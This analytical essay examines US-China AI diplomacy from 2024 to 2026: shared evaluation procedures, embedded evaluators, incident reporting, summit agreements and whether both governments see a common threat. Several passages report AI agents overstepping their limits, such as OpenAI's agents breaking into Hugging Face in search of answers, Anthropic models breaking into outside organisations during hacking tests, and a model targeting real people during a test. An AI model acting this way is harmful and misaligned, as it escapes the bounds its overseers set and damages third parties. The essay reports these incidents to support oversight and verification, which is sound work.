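American and Chinese teams could start with a model that has no secrets to protect, each testing Kimi K3.1 Pro by the same written procedure and comparing the scores. If one team got 30% and the other 60%, they would know that the procedure was too loose before either had used it on a secret model. This would let them address the measurement problem first, with almost no risk to security.

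The two governments would also have to decide who writes the questions. Published questions soon get into training data, while questions that only one government has seen might be unfair to the other's models. Each government could write half of the test and reveal its half on the day of testing. They might not need to reveal the questions at all, since Bucknall and colleagues report that early demonstrations of secure test environments have kept the test data private.

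In a China Daily article summarised by ITIF, Daniel Castro argues that the two countries do not need to have the same laws or regulations to cooperate on research, incident reporting and red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker). But even if their laboratories follow identical procedures, each country may not believe what the other's laboratories report.

### Outside evaluators inside a company

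In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a first pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators with enough access could reduce several of the errors above by raising the token budget, testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and looking for test questions in the training data. They could also ask about models that the company has not released.

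Most outside reviewers have had less access than that. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment relied only on the company's internal risk report, though Anthropic has since promised evaluators better access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto gives a suspicious foreign government a reason to discount the result, and Anthropic did redact much of the evidence in METR's separate assessment of its AI research.

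Wagman points out that embedded evaluators solve the problem inside a laboratory but not between rivals. Beijing has no particular reason to trust METR, and Washington would not let a Chinese evaluator work inside OpenAI. Both governments might accept evaluators from a third country they trusted, if those evaluators reported only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. Each government would have to believe that the evaluators had seen the strongest model and had not passed anything else to the other side. Few countries have both the expertise and enough independence from the two powers.

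### Reports of real incidents

An incident can be more convincing than a test because it leaves evidence outside the developer's control. Hugging Face had its own records of the July break-in, so OpenAI could not have credibly denied that its agents could break into a real company. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July testing incident on the same day, so readers could compare the government's account with the developer's. Nobody had to decide whether that test was realistic enough, because Mythos 5 targeted real people.

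A lack of reported incidents is much weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins at outside organisations after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. They revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It deserves credit for publishing this, but it might not have found the fourth break-in when it did had it not been preparing material for an outsider.

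Governments have stronger reasons than companies to hide an embarrassing accident. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should receive which details. The United States and China could begin with incidents that affect computers outside the reporting country, because the victim would have its own records to compare with the report.

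## Whether Washington and Beijing see a common threat

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement suggests that both governments think something could go badly wrong. But they may not fear the same thing, since rivals who mainly fear each other also have good reasons to set up such a channel.

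Whether a danger exists and whether governments recognise it are separate questions, and a common threat restrains rivals only if both believe in it.

### What would count as recognition

Outsiders can only infer what a government believes from what it says, the channels it opens, the rules it accepts and the advantages it gives up.

Official statements are the weakest evidence that Washington and Beijing see a common threat, because an official can warn about AI and approve a bigger AI programme the next day. A warning is somewhat more informative when a government addresses it to its own officials than when it gives it to foreign reporters.

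Opening a communication channel takes a little more effort, but rivals do it for many reasons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because each feared the other's missiles and a misunderstanding about them. The threat was mutual, in that each country endangered the other, and the hotline did not change that.

Shared rules are better evidence that the two governments see a common threat, because each has to enforce them against its own companies. The strongest evidence would be a government giving up something it values. For example, Washington could let Chinese telecom companies use the best American model to repair their networks, or Beijing could stop its companies from publishing model weights that win them customers abroad.

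Giving up an important advantage can be much stronger evidence that a government sees a common threat than issuing a warning, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government sees a common threat. If 90% of governments that saw one would issue a warning, and so would 70% of those that didn't, a warning should raise the observer's estimate only to 56%. If 20% of governments that saw a common threat would give up an important advantage, but only 2% of the others would, seeing a government do so should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%. Seeing it keep the advantage should lower the estimate only to 45%, because most governments would do that whatever they believed.

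### Geneva and Lima in 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese member, writes that the Geneva talks achieved nothing of substance because of differing views of the threat, differing policies and the political transition in the United States.

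That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic but takes it as evidence that rivals can agree about risks humanity cannot accept.

By the tests above, the statement is weak evidence that the two countries recognize a common threat. Neither was publicly planning to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, so neither gave up a known advantage. The statement also leaves a large gap, because a person can make the final decision and still rely on an AI system that has mistaken a flock of birds for incoming missiles. Nobody can check compliance from outside, since an inspector would have to see how each country's nuclear command works.

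Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, according to Zheng, but official talks did not resume that year.

### The Beijing summit in May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, five weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials at first suspected Americans were exaggerating the model's abilities or looking for an excuse to restrict Chinese access. According to Lee, they then became concerned that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed.

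Beijing's fear of AI is real, but it is only partly a fear of a common threat. A country worried that its rival has a tool it lacks can solve the problem by getting the tool. If Beijing had instead feared that criminals would use the model against everybody, getting its own copy would not have been enough.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a protocol to keep powerful AI out of the hands of non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Lee thought China had an incentive to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. Fudan University, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Washington and Beijing had narrowed their AI agenda to three risks, one of which was unexpected failure or loss of control.

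At the summit, the leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The spokesperson spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but named no particular danger. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that Bessent would lead the American side, and Trump confirmed the plan two days later. The planned agenda covered military power, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and disruption to labour markets. Only part of this agenda concerns a common threat, since a change in military power usually helps one side at the other's expense.

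Both countries also continued to treat each other as rivals. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese companies around the time of the trip and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. A government that believes its rival is stealing its best models will hesitate to show that rival how it tests them.

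### Two refusals and an agreement in September

On the weekend of 12 September, the leaders of several American AI companies called for slower development. The Chinese and American governments dismissed the idea almost at once. China's Foreign Ministry called it "fearmongering". Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" and said the only guardrail the country needed was a president with a high IQ, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

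The terms "fearmongering" and "hoax" both dismiss the danger itself, whereas a government could reject a slowdown and still believe in the danger. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute China's response partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Singer doubts that China's position is permanent and thinks it may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

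Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit, and American officials proposed a dialogue in which each side would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". On 24 September, Trump said he expected no new AI guardrails from the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was also China's position.

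The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue and an incident channel at the end of the visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh of the eight. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. That assessment is fair, given how few details the channel has. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. These gaps matter in cases like the Hugging Face attack. The victim was an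 American company, so Washington could have decided that Beijing had no need to know, but Beijing would have had good reason to want a warning about agents that were breaking into other people's servers in search of answers.

The September agreement is a confidence-building measure in Lonergan's sense and a sensible precaution against accidental escalation. It opens a channel between the two countries but sets no rules about what either may build.

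### Qiushi and "joint guardrails" in November

An essay published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

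*Qiushi* is a better source than a remark to foreign reporters, because the Party uses it to explain ideas to its own officials. The essay could still reflect only the journal's view. It does not call for slower development, and a reader in Beijing could take it as a reason for more safety research, tighter supervision of companies or faster progress towards systems that China controls.

On the day the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China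 Safety Coordination* (2026).

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

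If a human has to take part in every military decision, an AI system cannot choose a target by itself. But if a human only has to approve the launch of a major operation, a general could approve an attack in the morning and let AI choose targets for the rest of the day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

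Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention joint guardrails or military AI, and it presents these steps as Xi's proposal, whereas Trump and Bessent described agreements.

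| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the September dialogue** | AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| **Limits discussed in Shenzhen** | Xi wants better coordination and human control | Trump says the leaders agreed to joint guardrails |
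| **Military AI in Shenzhen** | Not mentioned | Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans must take part |

The White House says the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's list of agreements uses "AI" throughout. Because the two governments' accounts differ even on the name, outsiders should be cautious about an unwritten weapons agreement that only one of them has described.

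### The case for a common foe

Thomas Friedman made the best-known version of the argument in a New York Times column shortly before the May summit, republished in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026). In 1972, Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong overcame decades of hostility because both feared the Soviet Union. Friedman thinks spreading disorder now poses a similar threat to both countries, mainly because AI could give tiny groups enormous power. In his example, two men in a cave with a laptop, a satellite internet connection and the latest models could attack any society's infrastructure. He thinks the two countries can no longer postpone cooperating on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

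The evidence supports part of the case for a common threat. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in software that both countries use, and a Chinese company published a comparable model in November. But there is not yet evidence that such models let a small group with few resources threaten either country. British officials reported more AI-assisted attacks that autumn, in which criminals used weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

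The comparison with 1972 is also weaker than it sounds, because Nixon and Mao could not turn the Soviet Union into an asset, whereas Washington and Beijing each hope to own the strongest AI. Friedman's common foe is really whoever misuses AI, so each country can oppose that foe and still want more AI for itself.

The Brookings essays develop the argument more carefully. They seem to predate the May summit, since Zheng calls for reviving a dialogue that the leaders then agreed to hold. Kyle Chan, from the American side, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers choose whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. If American companies block a dangerous request and one popular Chinese model answers it, the American precautions achieve little. Chan therefore proposes setting common guidelines for what models may help with and sharing information about people who try to misuse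 them.

Chan also wants an emergency line for attacks that appear to come from the wrong country. A criminal group might break into an American power company and leave evidence pointing to Beijing. A call could at least let Chinese officials deny responsibility and offer their own records before Washington retaliated. Xiao (2026) adds in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack, so on this view the common danger includes the two governments' own reactions.

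Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese delegation, breaks the risk from non-state actors into five dimensions:

- how much AI adds to the skills an attacker already has
- how far automation increases the speed and scale of the harm
- how hard it is to identify the attacker
- whether AI combines with another sensitive field, such as biology, chemistry or autonomous machines
- whether it meets weak institutions, such as police forces that don't cooperate across borders or online platforms that answer to nobody

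Qi argues that the systemic danger comes from combinations of factors. AI tools for biological design become most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. A fabricated video may do little harm by itself but a lot during an organised campaign in an unstable country.

The tests behind capability thresholds can measure how much a model helps an attacker and perhaps how well it automates the work, but they measure almost nothing about whether the police in two countries will cooperate. Two governments could therefore set identical thresholds and still face very different levels of danger. They could also reduce the danger substantially without limiting any model, for example by checking laboratory suppliers or tracing criminals together.

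Zheng sees restricting what terrorists and criminals can get as politically attractive because neither the United States nor China would have to slow its own AI development. Zheng compares this with the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which controlled materials, made governments responsible for people in their territory and spread the view that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI is much easier to obtain and copy than nuclear materials, so Zheng expects cooperation between the two powers to fail unless other countries join.

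For the same reason, non-state actors are a fairly easy test of whether governments recognize a common threat. Governments that agree to keep dangerous AI help from terrorists may still see no common threat in the systems they build for themselves. Qi similarly wants cooperation to address specific problems, proceed in small steps and leave lawful AI development alone, so that it neither burdens legitimate innovation nor widens the gap between rich and poor countries.

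### The case that rivalry still comes first

The most direct objection is that leaders on both sides keep saying that winning matters. In September, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent, in the same interview where he described the agreement on military AI, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Under China's five-year plan, the country is to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Lee says Beijing is concerned about the misuse of AI agents but also hopes they will let China leap ahead.

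If both governments think a lead in AI protects them, greater danger can make each of them develop it faster. Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military AI. That is plausible for a rule about who approves an attack, but a limit on the strongest models would directly affect the competition.

Chinese suspicion of containment is another obstacle. Xiao warns that treating China only as a rival leaves less room for practical cooperation. Even a sincere American proposal to limit frontier AI could fail because Beijing sees it as one more restriction, especially if it arrives in the same week as new limits on chips.

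China trails the United States in AI, which makes the suspicion worse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress and offer to drop the threat in return for a deal that binds both countries.

The earlier game shows how the prospect of second place can make a state accept more risk. Each state got 7 if both refrained, got 10 if it crossed the threshold alone, and lost 100 in a disaster. Suppose China values mutual restraint at only 4 because it would preserve the American lead. If the United States refrains, China then does better to cross when the risk of disaster is below 6%, instead of 3%. A throttling threat that reduced China's gain from crossing alone from 10 to 7 would return that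 cutoff to 3%. An offer that raised the value of restraint from 4 to 7, perhaps through access to American medical and defensive tools, would have the same effect.

Unlike the threat, the offer doesn't confirm China's suspicions. The threat also works only if the United States can carry it out, and cutting China off from American chips has less effect as China learns to do without them.

Companies that are catching up may also picture the danger differently. According to jacquesthibs, many people at Chinese AI companies now expect AI to match humans but don't take seriously the idea that it will far surpass them. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the remarks by Huawei's Eric Xu that Chinese AI is not yet advanced enough for the risks to be felt. People who expect an AI about as clever as a good engineer have less reason to worry about losing control of it. At the same time, the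 Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

The two governments also mean different things by security. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the regime and the Party as well as to international security. Beijing might treat a chatbot that encourages criticism of the Communist Party as a safety failure, while Washington might consider it free speech. American officials would not want to help prevent such criticism, and might suspect that any Chinese proposal on "misuse and abuse" covers it. But the Party's emphasis on control also gives it a strong reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

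Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, doubts arms control on more practical grounds. It is easier when weapons need large, distinctive buildings, and computers and biological laboratories usually don't need them. Countries have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon supports more modest measures, such as screening customers who want to make genetic material and relying on scientists to notice what their colleagues are doing. He doubts that these will be enough unless the major powers share a purpose, and ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist.

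The largest AI data centres are easier to find than O'Hanlon's argument suggests. His argument is stronger for published models, which can run in thousands of ordinary buildings. But it is about whether an agreement would work, and a government could accept all of it and still be fully convinced that the threat is shared.

Neither government has clearly given up an advantage because of a shared danger. The closest apparent exception, involving Nvidia's H200 chips, has other explanations. In December 2025, Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell the chips to China. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that none had arrived by the May summit because the Communist Party restricted purchases. By Lee's account, officials feared depending on American technology while China was building its own, so the missing chips don't show that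 China was holding back its AI. Washington's willingness to sell doesn't show that it saw a common threat either, since Nvidia stood to make money and the US government still did not let the company export its most advanced chips to China.

### Capability, incident or bargain

Each diplomatic step could have followed from a new AI capability, a visible incident or ordinary bargaining between governments. The dates only partly separate these explanations.

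Bargaining explains the 2024 statement best. Biden was in his last months in office, the promise required little of either side, and it gave the two governments a point of agreement in a tense relationship. No AI disaster had preceded the statement, and no new model had made it urgent.

The case that AI capability changed views in Washington and Beijing is strongest for May 2026. Lee thinks the limited release of Mythos at least partly drove the momentum for AI talks before the summit. Paul Triolo, a colleague of Lee's at the Asia Society, likewise thinks it sharpened worries in both capitals about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The shift in Chinese opinion is especially strong evidence because it followed initial disbelief and concerned a specific weakness in Chinese networks. The Brookings authors had apparently already made the argument about non-state actors, but the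 model gave leaders a reason to listen to it.

The Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted the decision to hold talks, which the leaders agreed to in May. Reuters reported the details on 21 July, only a day after OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack.

A sense of common threat may have influenced the form of the September agreement. A channel for incidents is an obvious response after American and Chinese models both got past the limits of their tests that summer. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also attributes AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risk. But Xi's travel plans determined the date, and both leaders needed something to announce. The best explanation is probably that AI capabilities and incidents led the two governments to discuss AI, while bargaining set the deadline and kept the agreement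 vague.

The governments' refusals in mid-September are hard to explain by AI capabilities or incidents, because both should have made them more willing to agree. Beijing was responding to American companies that wanted a slowdown while they were ahead, and Trump was responding to critics at home. An incident that persuades engineers may do little to persuade officials who think their opponents are exploiting it.

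November is the hardest case to interpret. Within eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" to announcing joint guardrails. AI had become more capable, and the outages that began on 12 November had just reminded officials how much depends on fragile computer networks. But Trump's party had also lost the midterm elections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, saying that both governments may want to start with something relatively easy to show results. Chen was referring to farm trade and considered AI contentious. But an unwritten promise of guardrails is much easier to produce than an agreement on chips, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. Bargaining is therefore enough to explain Trump's announcement, even if he had also become more worried.

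The *Qiushi* essay is harder to explain as an attempt to win a concession from Washington, because it was written for Party officials and could embarrass the ministry that had called similar warnings fearmongering two months earlier. Growing concern among Chinese experts is a more natural explanation, although the Party may also have wanted to look responsible just before hosting APEC.

### Disbelief, distrust and silence

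A government may believe in the danger even if it has made no sacrifice. In the earlier game, at a risk of 4%, a state that fully understood the danger would still cross the threshold if it thought its rival less than 50% likely to hold back. From outside, it would look the same as a state that had never worried. More evidence of danger might persuade a government that disbelieves, but one that distrusts its rival needs better ways to check what the rival is doing.

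Neither government has a single opinion. Bessent was negotiating an incident channel within days of Trump's "hoax" remark, and the Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Lee describes a contest in Beijing between officials who put security first and those who want faster development. A Foreign Ministry insult and an essay in *Qiushi* may come from people who disagree, and outsiders can't tell which of them Xi agrees with.

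Governments also edit their official accounts of summits. Trump may have overstated a polite nod from Xi, or Beijing may have left out a promise it didn't want to defend at home. Only a joint text, a second Chinese source or later conduct could settle what the leaders agreed to in Shenzhen.

Any successes of the incident channel may never become public. If an American official warned Beijing about a runaway agent and got help removing it, both the official and the company that had lost control of the agent would have strong reasons to keep the call secret.
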